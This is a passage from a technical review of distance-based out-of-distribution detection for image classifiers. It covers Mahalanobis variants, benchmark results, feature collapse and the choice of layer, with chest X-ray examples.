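Feature vectors differ in length as well as direction. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and tends to be large when the network responds strongly to an image. Normalisation divides each vector by its length, z/‖z‖, so that (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Sun and colleagues normalise vectors before searching for neighbours. In their ImageNet tests, the share of outliers that the monitor accepted was 61 percentage points higher without normalisation. Familiar images had longer vectors than outliers, so their vectors lay far apart even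 when they pointed in similar directions.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, apply the same step to the Mahalanobis distance. They first tested its two assumptions on several large image classifiers. In one, SwinV2-B, the vectors' lengths varied much more than they would in Gaussian clouds, and the spread differed considerably from class to class. Images with short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Müller and Hein trace this to classes whose vectors differ in average length. The pooled matrix averages over all classes, so it can overstate the normal spread among shorter vectors and give an unfamiliar image with a short vector a small distance.

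A plain black image produces little activity in the network and hence a short vector, so the monitor may accept it even though it is obviously abnormal. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the monitor accepted at least 10% of its images. With the plain Mahalanobis distance, SwinV2-B failed 10 tests and another network failed 14. After normalisation, both passed all 17.

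Across 44 networks trained on ImageNet, normalisation lowered the average share of outliers accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, but it made three networks worse. For two of these, the lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts, so there was little to correct.

The monitor stores the same quantities as before, computed from the normalised vectors. It now assumes that the *directions* of the vectors form similar clouds in every class. The drawback is that the score ignores a vector's length. The vector (0.3, 0.4) also becomes (0.6, 0.8), so an image that produces the same features as a familiar one at a tenth of the strength gets the same score.

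### ViM and two variants from 2026

ViM, a score from 2022, combines a distance with the network's output. It finds the principal subspace, made up of the directions in which the training features vary most, and measures a new vector's distance from it, called the residual. According to *MahaVar*, ViM turns the residual into the score of an imaginary extra class and passes it through the softmax with the scores of the real classes. It uses the extra class's probability to measure how strange the input is. In the two-dimensional example, the principal subspace would be the horizontal axis, so A would have a residual of 0 and B a residual of 0.5. ViM assumes that familiar inputs stay near this subspace, and it must store the subspace and the weights of the last layer.

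*MahaVar* keeps the normalised Mahalanobis distance and adds a term for the distances to the other classes. A familiar image usually lies close to one class and far from the rest, whereas an outlier tends to be moderately far from all of them. The score is

D(z) − α · V(z)

where V is the variance of the distances to all the class means and α is a weight. Take two images whose squared distances to three classes are 20, 100 and 100 for one, and 20, 30 and 40 for the other. The nearest-class distance is 20 for both. The variances are about 1,422 and 67, so with α = 0.05 the scores are about −51 and 17, and the second image counts as much farther.

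This requires no extra storage, but it assumes that the class means are roughly equally far apart, which is only possible if the network has enough features. The average gain in AUROC was about 0.012 on a ResNet-50, which has twice as many features as there are classes in ImageNet, and 0.003 on a network with 768 features. The best α also differed between networks, and it was chosen in the experiments using example outliers, which designers often lack. A version of the score without α did about as well on the ResNet-50.

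*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces distances with ranges. The method divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature within each cluster. The basic version of the score counts how many of a new input's features fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class. In the two-dimensional example, a thousand training points would typically extend about 32 on either side of the mean in the first feature and 0.32 in the second, so A would score 0 and B would score 1.

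For each cluster, the method stores only the two ends of each feature's range, so the summary is compact and easy to update. The method treats every combination of values within those ranges as familiar. This can go wrong if two features always rise and fall together in training, because the box formed by the ranges also contains corners where one is high and the other low. Splitting a class into more clusters makes those corners smaller.

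### How outlying training points hide new ones

All these summaries are computed from the training set, including any strange images it contains. Suppose the two-dimensional example has 1,000 ordinary training points plus ten faulty images at (0, 4). The faulty images are only 1% of the data, but they raise the variance of the second feature from 0.01 to about 0.17. The squared Mahalanobis distance of B drops from 25 to about 1.3, and B now ranks closer than A. Statisticians call this effect masking. A bounding box around all the points would be even more sensitive, since a single faulty image at (0, 4) would extend it far enough to include B. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out training images that the network misclassifies or is unsure about.

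Nearest-neighbour scores are less sensitive to isolated outliers in the training data, provided k is large. With k = 1, one odd training image is enough to give a similar new image a low distance score. With k = 50, ten such training images are not enough, but a group of more than 50 would be.

In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) separated typical feature values from extreme ones in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and measured how far each kind lay from new images. The typical values were closer to familiar images than to outliers, as the method requires, but the extreme values were closer to outliers that resemble the training data than to familiar images.

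The proposed remedy, clipping, sets a limit for each feature on how far a stored value may lie from the mean, based on a percentile of the training data, and moves any value beyond the limit back to it. With a limit of 0.3 in the example, the ten faulty images would count as (0, 0.3) and the squared distance of B would recover to about 23. On iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, the share of outliers that the k-nearest-neighbour score accepted fell by 5.65 percentage points with clipping.

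Clipping cannot distinguish a faulty image from a rare but genuine one, so it carries the same risk as deleting odd-looking images from the training set.

### Benchmark results

Researchers usually separate *far* outliers, which look very different from the training data, from *near* outliers, which look similar to it but belong to other classes. The table shows results that *MahaVar* reports for ImageNet, averaged over three networks. Each figure is an FPR@95 in percent, so lower is better. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain near outliers, and the other three sets contain far ones.

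| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 83 | 74 | 52 | 62 | 62 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 89 | 76 | 57 | 37 | 57 |
| Mahalanobis | 85 | 74 | 48 | 51 | 56 |
| ViM | 84 | 70 | 39 | 35 | 45 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 78 | 62 | 22 | 35 | 39 |
| MahaVar | 76 | 59 | 16 | 36 | 37 |

The better distance scores detect far outliers more reliably than the softmax probability does. MahaVar missed about one in six of the iNaturalist images, while the softmax probability missed half. But even the best score in the table missed more than half of the near outliers.

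Some individual networks do much better than these averages. Müller and Hein report that with the network ConvNeXtV2-B, the normalised Mahalanobis distance accepted only 1.3% of the outliers from iNaturalist and 7.8% of those from OpenImage-O. Near outliers were still harder to detect, and it accepted 22.4% of those from NINCO and 46.9% of those from SSB-Hard.

Better covariance estimates also help with near outliers. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead of keeping it fixed. On tests with near outliers and small networks, this raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.69 to 0.80.

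Distance scores do not always perform best. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, *MahaVar* reports an FPR@95 of 45.6% for its own method, worse than the 39.8% for the energy score, which uses only the network's class scores. On the ResNet-50, some methods that rescale the network's activations also did slightly better than MahaVar's method, but they did far worse on the two transformer networks in the comparison.

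The boundary between near and far is partly a convention. Liu and colleagues and *MahaVar* both follow the OpenOOD benchmark project, but Liu and colleagues use iNaturalist as their example of near outliers, while *MahaVar* counts it as far. The "outlier" label is also sometimes wrong. Müller and Hein note that most of OpenOOD's outlier sets contain some images of ImageNet classes, so a monitor that correctly accepts one of these images is scored as wrong. NINCO is an exception because its makers removed such images.

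The choice of network matters more than the choice of formula. Müller and Hein tested some of the distance scores in the table on 44 networks and five outlier sets. The average results range from 34.9% for the normalised Mahalanobis distance to 48.9% for the k-nearest-neighbour score. For the normalised Mahalanobis distance alone, the figure ranges from 17.7% on the best network to 52.5% on the worst.

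## Abnormal inputs whose features look familiar

Premise 2 is that the features keep the differences that make a case abnormal. If training has removed those differences from the features, no distance formula can recover them.

### What training discards

Information that doesn't help to reduce classification errors can disappear during training. Suppose a much simpler emphysema network receives only two measurements of each X-ray, the darkness of the lungs (x₁) and the displacement of a rib (x₂), and computes one feature from them:

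z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

Emphysema makes the lungs look darker, so training increases a₁. If no training image shows a displaced rib, x₂ is always 0 and a₂ doesn't affect the errors. Most training procedures also use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which shrinks a₂ a little at every step. By the end a₂ may be close to 0, so that even a badly displaced rib barely changes the feature. Adding X-rays with displaced ribs to the training set would not help if displaced ribs were equally common in patients with and without emphysema. In that case x₂ would only add noise to the classification, and training would shrink a₂ faster.

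*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for linear networks with weight decay. The best weights can ignore every direction that carries no information about the label, so an outlier that differs from a familiar input only in such directions gets nearly the same features.

Engineers also discard some information on purpose. They often train on recoloured or cropped copies of each image so that the features depend less on colour and position. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that this conflicts with using the same network to detect changes in appearance. Giving the same answer for a bright and a dark X-ray is good in a classifier, but it makes the outputs a poor guide to whether the exposure has changed.

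In an earlier paper, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, make a more general argument from information theory. They consider a network trained to minimise

I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where x is the image, z its feature vector, y its label and β a weight. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Information about the label lowers the total if β is large enough, and any other information about the image raises it. At the minimum, the features therefore contain nothing about properties that are independent of the label. The paper's example is Barney, a purple cartoon character, whom a network might classify as a dinosaur while ignoring that he is purple.

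Ordinary training minimises classification errors rather than this formula, usually with a penalty on the weights. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, so researchers need experiments to find out how much information survives.

### Neural collapse

Training also shrinks the differences between images of the same class. If it continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the feature vectors of each class keep moving closer together. Researchers call the end state neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

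1. All training images of a class have the same feature vector, the class mean.
2. The class means are equally far from the overall mean and as far from one another as possible. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
3. The last layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

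*MahaVar* credits Papyan and colleagues with the discovery and notes that complete collapse takes prolonged training, although the trend appears earlier in many kinds of network.

If the emphysema network collapsed completely, its 38,353 training images would occupy only two points in a 2,048-dimensional space. Their feature vectors would contain nothing about age, posture or exposure beyond what the diagnosis implies. A new X-ray need not land on either point, because neural collapse describes only the familiar images. But a network can still map unfamiliar inputs to regions of the feature space where familiar ones lie, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls *feature collapse*.

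Neural collapse can help or hurt detection, depending on how much closer the outliers move to the class mean. Suppose familiar images have a standard deviation of 1 unit around their class mean, an outlier lies 3 units away, and training then reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. If the outlier's distance shrinks to 1, it is ten standard deviations from the mean instead of three and is easier to detect. If its distance shrinks to 0.1, it is only one standard deviation away and looks ordinary.

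The experimental evidence is mixed. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) builds on the observation that the features of familiar inputs form clusters, while the features of outliers deviate from those clusters. *NECO* (2023) also uses collapse to detect outliers. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan measured collapse at different layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes and found that layers with more collapse detected outliers better (correlation 0.77). However, later layers differ from earlier ones in other ways, so collapse may not be the cause. The experiment also used the energy score, which is not a distance.

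*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports the opposite effect. In its experiments, adding CenterLoss, a penalty that makes each class more compact, made detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes failures to detect simple geometric patterns to the compression. Harun and colleagues and *Beyond the Class Subspace* cite work by Haas and colleagues for opposite conclusions about whether collapse helps.

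### Unseen classes that resemble familiar ones

Li and colleagues argue that the user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a distance score measures whether its features are far from those of the training images. They also argue that no small change to the formula can fix this, because a classifier trained only on familiar classes may never have learned the features that distinguish other inputs from those classes.

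They demonstrated the problem with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) to an accuracy of 95%. When they used dogs as outliers, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the two directions along which the features varied most, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. Fur and ears are enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both, so training did not require any feature that differs between cats and dogs.

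Switching to a confidence score does not solve this, because the network computes its output from the same features. Li and colleagues also trained LeNet-5, a small and much older design, on cars and trucks. It classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

These examples show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. Dogs look more like cats than most things do, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. Inputs that overlap in a plot of two directions may still be separated along others.

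Li and colleagues addressed some of these limits in a larger experiment. They used four networks trained on ImageNet to collect feature vectors from familiar images and three sets of outliers. They then trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell the two groups apart and tested it on held-out vectors. The oracle had a great advantage over a real monitor, which has no labelled outliers to learn from, but it still could not fully separate the groups on the harder sets.

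Performance improved only slowly with network size. The largest network in the comparison was a version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained without labels on a huge image collection. The hardest outliers came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On this set, the oracle still had an error (one minus the AUROC) of more than 5% with DINOv2's features. This means that it ranked more than one in twenty pairs of a familiar image and an outlier in the wrong order, not that a monitor would miss 5% of the outliers.

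### Whether the remaining error is irreducible

Li and colleagues call this error "irreducible" and conclude that no method based on the same features could avoid it. A linear classifier cannot establish that, because its score is a weighted sum of the features and so changes at a constant rate in any direction. Suppose there is one feature, familiar images have values between −1 and 1, and half the outliers are at −3 and half at 3. If the linear score rises with the feature, it ranks the outliers at 3 above every familiar image and those at −3 below, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, even though distance from 0, computed from the same feature, separates the groups perfectly.

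The Mahalanobis distance contains squared terms, so it could in principle beat a linear oracle, and a more flexible classifier might do better still. The oracle's error is therefore an upper estimate of the irreducible error, which could be much lower. This estimate also applies only to the features of one layer in one network, since another network may keep information that this one discards.

In practice the objection makes less difference than it might seem. Across the networks that Li and colleagues compared on ImageNet-OOD, the best of six standard scores always had a lower AUROC than the linear oracle. If the features contain a curved boundary between familiar images and outliers, the standard scores did not find it. (Part of the shortfall comes from features that are irrelevant to the outliers in question, which is a problem for premise 3.)

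Further results support the explanation that networks keep what their training requires. The ImageNet-OOD photographs come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. Networks first trained on this larger collection were much better at detecting the ImageNet-OOD images, with little change in accuracy on the 1,000 familiar classes. They had already learned to recognise things that later served as outliers. Pretraining can therefore make benchmark results misleading, because the network may have learned from the same images that are supposed to be unfamiliar.

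If training keeps only what separates the classes, then adding a class for outliers should make the network keep more. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines and had a third class for "other", which they filled with cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the familiar classes. The remedy works if the designer can predict what kind of outlier will turn up. (A related method, which trains the network to be uncertain about example outliers, has side effects on accuracy.)

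### Networks trained in a single visual domain

Premise 2 is especially doubtful when all the training images look alike in some way. ImageNet's classes range from fish to fire engines, so a network needs many different features to tell them apart. Chest X-rays, by contrast, are all grey, frontal views of the chest. Recognising that an image is an X-ray would help a network reject a photograph of a dog, but it doesn't help distinguish one chest from another.

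*Domain Feature Collapse* reports that networks trained on medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% when the outliers were handwritten digits, which anyone can tell apart from a medical scan. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to the shape of the feature space. They split the covariance matrix of the training features into two parts:

Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

The first part measures how far the class means are from the overall mean, and the second measures how far images are from their own class mean. The means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions, just as two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane. If the variation within classes disappears, all the variance lies in these directions, which Yang and colleagues call the class subspace.

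They measure the concentration by the effective rank. This takes the variance along each uncorrelated direction as a share pᵢ of the total and computes

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of the variance have an effective rank of 4. Three directions with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% have an effective rank of about 1.9, because most of the variance lies along one of them.

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of eight image collections, leaving out about a third of the classes to use as outliers from the same domain. The collections were microscope images of colon and kidney tissue, satellite images (EuroSAT), grey product photographs of clothes, and photographs of food, rocks, yoga poses and rubbish. Outliers from other domains included digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

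Their FPR@95 is the reverse of the one defined earlier. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and report the false-alarm rate, the share of familiar images that the monitor also flags. The last two columns of the table show this rate for outliers from other domains.

| Images | Training classes | Effective rank | Share of variance within classes | False alarms, Mahalanobis | False alarms, k-nearest-neighbour |
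|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 1% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Clothes | 7 | 6.2 | 3% | 6.3% | 14.9% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2% | 52.2% | 62.8% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7% | 3.7% | 31.5% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65% | 30.2% | 33.9% |
| Satellite | 7 | 8.1 | 6% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Rubbish | 6 | 79.0 | 77% | 14.5% | 31.8% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 90% | 46.5% | 60.4% |

In the first six rows, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, although the features have 2,048 dimensions. Yang and colleagues count these six as severely collapsed. The rocks and the rubbish vary more within each class, and so do their features.

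Collapse does not predict which collections will have the most false alarms. With the Mahalanobis distance, the false-alarm rate averages about 20% over the six collapsed collections and about 30% over the other two. Other differences between the collections may explain this. The rock collection has 1,245 training images, fewer than the number of features, and the network classified 67% of its test images correctly. But the comparison does not support the idea that collapse is the main reason some monitors do worse than others.

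### Theorem 1 and the signal that survives

Yang and colleagues' Theorem 1 is about the k-nearest-neighbour distance. It assumes that familiar inputs have little of their feature vector outside the class subspace, so that the squared length of the outside part averages at most τ². The proof applies the same kind of assumption to outliers. The theorem also assumes that the two groups differ mainly in directions where familiar inputs hardly vary, which leaves only a small difference ε inside the class subspace. It concludes that

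W₁ ≤ Lε + 4Lτ²

where L is at most 1. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which one would have to shift the scores of the familiar inputs to turn them into the scores of the outliers. If ε and τ are both small, the two groups get nearly the same scores.

Detection can still work when the scores differ only slightly. Suppose every familiar vector lies exactly at (−1, 0) or (1, 0), the means of two classes, and every outlier lies 0.1 directly above one of them. The nearest-neighbour distance is 0 for familiar inputs and 0.1 for outliers, so every outlier scores above every familiar input and the AUROC is 1. These outliers would be hard to detect only if the familiar scores varied by about 0.1 or more.

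The example also exposes an error in the formula. With ε = 0 and τ = 0.1, the theorem allows a difference of at most 0.04, but the actual difference is 0.1. The first step of the proof produces a term proportional to τ, which the final statement replaces with τ². The difference still shrinks as τ does, so the qualitative point holds. Yang and colleagues present the result as a diagnostic tool, not a sharp guarantee.

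Their measurements suggest that the features retain a weak signal. They repeated the training with five different choices of left-out classes for each collection and measured how much of each feature vector lay outside the class subspace. The average amount was larger for outliers than for familiar inputs in 28 of 30 runs on the six collapsed collections and in all 10 runs on the other two. This is consistent with the theorem's assumptions, because both amounts can be small even when one is larger than the other.

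Whether a monitor can use this signal depends on the score. The Mahalanobis distance should amplify small deviations in directions where familiar inputs hardly vary. Yang and colleagues reply that the constant λ engineers add to the variances, as in the shrinkage example, limits this amplification. The outside part can contribute at most its squared length divided by λ. If its squared length is 0.01, the maximum contribution is 0.01 when λ is 1 and 100 when λ is 0.0001. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle only when λ is large compared with the signal.

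The results for the different scores are consistent with this explanation. Averaged over the eight collections, the false-alarm rate was 51.3% for the highest softmax probability, 35.0% for the k-nearest-neighbour distance and 25.6% for the Mahalanobis distance. The last layer of a collapsed network is largely insensitive to directions outside the class subspace. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions extra weight, while the nearest-neighbour distance does not. On the collapsed features from kidney tissue, the Mahalanobis distance had a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, compared with 31.5% for nearest neighbours.

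### General pretrained features

One remedy is to compute distances in the features of a different network, trained on a wide range of images. Yang and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to a small version of DINOv2 without training it on the eight collections. The average false-alarm rate was 1.09% for outliers from other domains and 81.21% for unseen classes from the same domain.

The colon images gave the most extreme result. To catch 95% of the images of unseen tissue types, the monitor had to flag every image of the types in the training set as well. The AUROC was about 0.29, so the unseen types mostly looked *more* familiar than the training types. An unknown disease on a chest X-ray is a similar case, because the image is still a chest X-ray. General features could be excellent for rejecting a holiday photograph but no help in detecting the disease.

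The general network's advantage on outliers from other domains also shrinks if engineers adapt it to their own task. After Yang and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on each collection, its false-alarm rate for these outliers rose to 22.3%.

DINOv2's features can distinguish some unseen classes from familiar ones, so Yang and colleagues go too far when they explain the failure within domains by saying that these features contain no structure that separates classes. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and scored each new feature vector by how improbable it was under a model of the familiar ones. With DINOv2's features, this score detected images of the unseen classes in CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.96, but the AUROC was only 0.57 for CIFAR-10 images with added noise,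 blur and similar damage. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the AUROC was up to 0.98 for damaged images but between 0.70 and 0.77 for the unseen classes.

DINOv2's features separate everyday objects well, but not types of colon tissue. Its developers also designed it so that damage to an image would have little effect on the features it produces. Like a classifier, a pretrained network keeps the information its training required, and the engineer has to check whether this includes signs of the abnormalities that matter.

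Combining networks can catch outliers that a single network would miss. Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a filter that flags images far from the training set in DINOv2's features, with a threshold that lets 99% of the training images pass, followed by a second monitor that uses the features of the task's own classifier. Bhuyan combines three pretrained networks and takes the highest of their outlier scores, which gave an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all four kinds of outlier tested. Each added monitor also adds false alarms. If three independent monitors each flagged 5% of ordinary images, together they would flag about 14%, so each needs a higher alarm threshold than it would alone.

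### Teacher-guided training

Yang and colleagues propose training the classifier to keep some of the general network's information. DINOv2 is the "teacher", whose weights stay fixed, and the classifier is the "student".

1. Run each training image through the teacher to get a second feature vector.
2. Remove from this vector the directions that separate the class means. What remains mostly reflects style, texture and how the image was taken.
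3. Train the student to classify the image and, with a small extra network, to predict the remainder from its own features.
4. After training, discard the teacher and the extra network.

The student can predict the remainder only if its features contain the relevant information, so training now preserves that information. The finished monitor runs no slower than before.

Yang and colleagues report that the average false-alarm rate for outliers from other domains fell by 11.61 percentage points for the Mahalanobis distance, from 25.55% to 13.94%. For nearest neighbours they report a fall of 12.87 points, though the averages in their table, 34.98% and 22.71%, differ by 12.27. The Mahalanobis figures are also uncertain, because averaging their results for the eight collections gives a fall from about 22.5% to 15.6%, or roughly 7 points.

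The gains were uneven. The Mahalanobis false-alarm rate fell from 12.7% to 0.7% for colon tissue but rose slightly for the yoga poses, from 30.2% to 31.7%, even though the effective rank increased from 4.5 to 47. More varied features are therefore not always more useful. Classification accuracy improved or barely changed on seven collections but fell by about 4 points on the yoga poses.

Unseen classes within the same domain remained difficult to detect. The average Mahalanobis false-alarm rate fell from 70.1% to 59.1%, so catching 95% of the unseen images still meant flagging more than half of the familiar ones. Yang and colleagues consider this problem largely unsolved.

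### Training that preserves distances

Another approach prevents feature collapse without a teacher by requiring the network to keep the features of different inputs different. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the usual method, a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the network may shrink or stretch distances between inputs.

Residual networks, such as the ResNets, offer a way to impose it. Each block adds a correction g(x) to its input, so that f(x) = x + g(x). If the correction changes by at most c times as much as the input, with c below 1, then for any two inputs x and x′

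(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

With c = 0.5, two inputs 10 units apart are between 5 and 15 units apart after the block. Engineers control c through spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights according to the most the layer can stretch any input.

The guarantee does not hold for the networks in common use. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, and a ResNet-50 reduces them to 2,048 features. No continuous function can do this without mapping some different inputs to the same point. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that the standard argument does not apply to the designs researchers use, and that a c above 1 often works better in practice.

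Another standard component, batch normalisation, rescales features during training and can stretch the distances between them. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) reports stretch factors of up to about 12 in trained ResNets, 95% of them above 1, so its method constrains batch normalisation too. On a simple artificial data set, the constrained network gave close to ideal uncertainty, while an unconstrained one made predictions with certainty even far from the training data.

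The constraint also depends on how the designer measures distance between inputs. Spectral normalisation normally uses the straight-line distance between pixel values. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* says that a suitable measure is hard to choose for complex data such as images. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) says that, depending on the measure, the features may still lose useful information.

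A change in exposure would move an X-ray farther in pixel distance than a broken rib would, because it alters every pixel. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* proves that, under fairly mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs. Blurring removes much of a fine fracture but leaves the change in exposure intact.

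## How the choice of layer and metric decides what counts as far

Premise 3 is that the distance gives an abnormality enough weight for a monitor to detect it. Even when a network's features record the abnormality, the monitor can miss it because the distance gives more weight to other differences. That weight depends on the layer that supplies the features and on the metric, the formula that turns them into a distance. An engineer has to choose both before knowing which outliers will appear.

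### Squares and rings on chest X-rays

Engineers commonly compute the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested whether this is the right layer. Using chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, they trained a ResNet-18 to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung. They held back 10% of the images and made an outlier from each by adding an artificial mark at a random position. Each outlier therefore differed from an ordinary image only in the mark.

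The researchers then computed a separate distance after every operation in the network, including each weighted sum and each ReLU. The first kind of mark was a grey square covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image. Larger squares were easier to detect, and distances from earlier layers detected squares better than distances from the last hidden layer. The second kind was a white ring, which was easiest to detect at a different depth.

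Lee and colleagues proposed adding up distances from several layers, with weights fitted to example outliers. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that weights that suited one mark worsened detection of the other.

### Pacemakers and patients of an unseen sex

They repeated the test with real outliers. The collection's own labels for medical devices were unreliable, so they checked half of its frontal X-rays by hand. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays without devices, and used X-rays with pacemakers as outliers. For a second task, they trained only on men and used women as outliers, again without devices. The table gives the AUROC for the ResNet-18 and for VGG16, an older design. (Whether the networks misdiagnosed these patients is a separate question.)

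| Score | Pacemaker, ResNet-18 | Pacemaker, VGG16 | Unseen sex, ResNet-18 | Unseen sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.566 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Mahalanobis, sum over layers | 0.645 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.630 |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.667 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.763 |

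At the last hidden layer, the distance was barely better than guessing and slightly worse than the softmax probability. At the best layers of the ResNet-18, the AUROC rose from 0.571 to 0.751 for pacemakers (after operation 51) and from 0.556 to 0.722 for unseen sex (after operation 44).

Anthony and Kamnitsas found these positions by testing every position on the outliers. The last row is therefore an upper limit for a single layer, and a hospital without examples of the outliers couldn't expect to reach it. The sum without the last hidden layer is more realistic because all its weights are equal, although the decision to leave out that layer also came from experiments with outliers.

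The results don't show why the last hidden layer did so badly. Its features may have lost most traces of the pacemaker, which would be a failure of premise 2, or the distance may have given too little weight to the traces that remained. A classifier trained on labelled feature vectors from that layer could help distinguish these explanations.

### One detector for each part of the network

Because different outliers showed up at different depths, Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed using several detectors. They divided each network into four parts at the points where the grid of positions shrinks. Within each part, they standardised the distances using their mean and standard deviation on the training data, then added them up. In the ResNet-18, the fourth part was best for detecting pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.761, and the third was best for unseen sex. In VGG16, the deepest part was best for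 both.

The system flags an image if the score from any of the four detectors exceeds that detector's threshold. Anthony and Kamnitsas tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that worked best on the pacemakers and the unseen sex. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of outliers flagged and the share of familiar images accepted. The four detectors reached 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum with optimised weights. They describe their result as an upper bound and acknowledge that finding thresholds for every kind of outlier would be difficult.

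An engineer with no example outliers could set the detectors' thresholds using only familiar images. But false alarms add up across detectors, so each threshold would have to be stricter than if its detector were used alone, and the detector best at finding pacemakers would miss more of them.

### Later work on layers

Later studies confirm that the best layer depends on the outliers, but they disagree about how poor a choice the last layer is. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, the Mahalanobis distance gives a better signal when it includes intermediate layers. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) computes the energy score, which normally uses the class scores, at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Using the outliers themselves to choose the best hidden layer raised the average AUROC from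 0.876 to 0.903 for near outliers and from 0.912 to 0.960 for far ones. Later layers tended to be best for detecting unseen classes, while early layers were good candidates for detecting images with blur, noise and similar damage.

In some layers, the outliers scored *lower* than familiar images, the opposite of what the method assumes. Guglielmo and Masana reversed the score for these layers before reporting the result, but an engineer would know to do this only after seeing the outliers. Guglielmo and Masana also tried three ways to combine all the layers without using any outliers. All three had a lower average AUROC than the ordinary energy score, for both near and far outliers.

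In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that the final layer was usually the best single layer for detecting outliers in large pretrained networks. However, they used confidence scores instead of distances. They computed the scores for earlier layers by passing those layers' features through an output stage trained for the final layer, which puts the earlier layers at a disadvantage.

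Combining the final layer with a few others often helped, but the best combination differed between datasets. One proposal is to choose the combination whose scores vary least on familiar images, which requires no outliers. In one network, with ImageNet as the familiar data, this reduced the average share of outliers accepted from 42.3% to 30.7%. However, the share rose from 37.4% to 45.6% for photographs of scenes, one of the four outlier sets.

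Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, tested how well layer weights fitted on one set of outliers carry over to another. The fitted weights were higher for early layers with some medical outliers, and higher for deep layers with outliers to ImageNet. Weights fitted on SSB-Hard and NINCO differed even though both are sets of near outliers to ImageNet. A weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances, calibrated on outliers, averaged an AUROC of 0.984 on medical images and 0.544 on ImageNet.

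Their own method, PRISM, avoids choosing a layer or fitting weights:

1. Average the features of several layers over all positions, divide each layer's vector by its length, and join them into one long vector.
2. Find the 512 directions along which the training vectors vary most.
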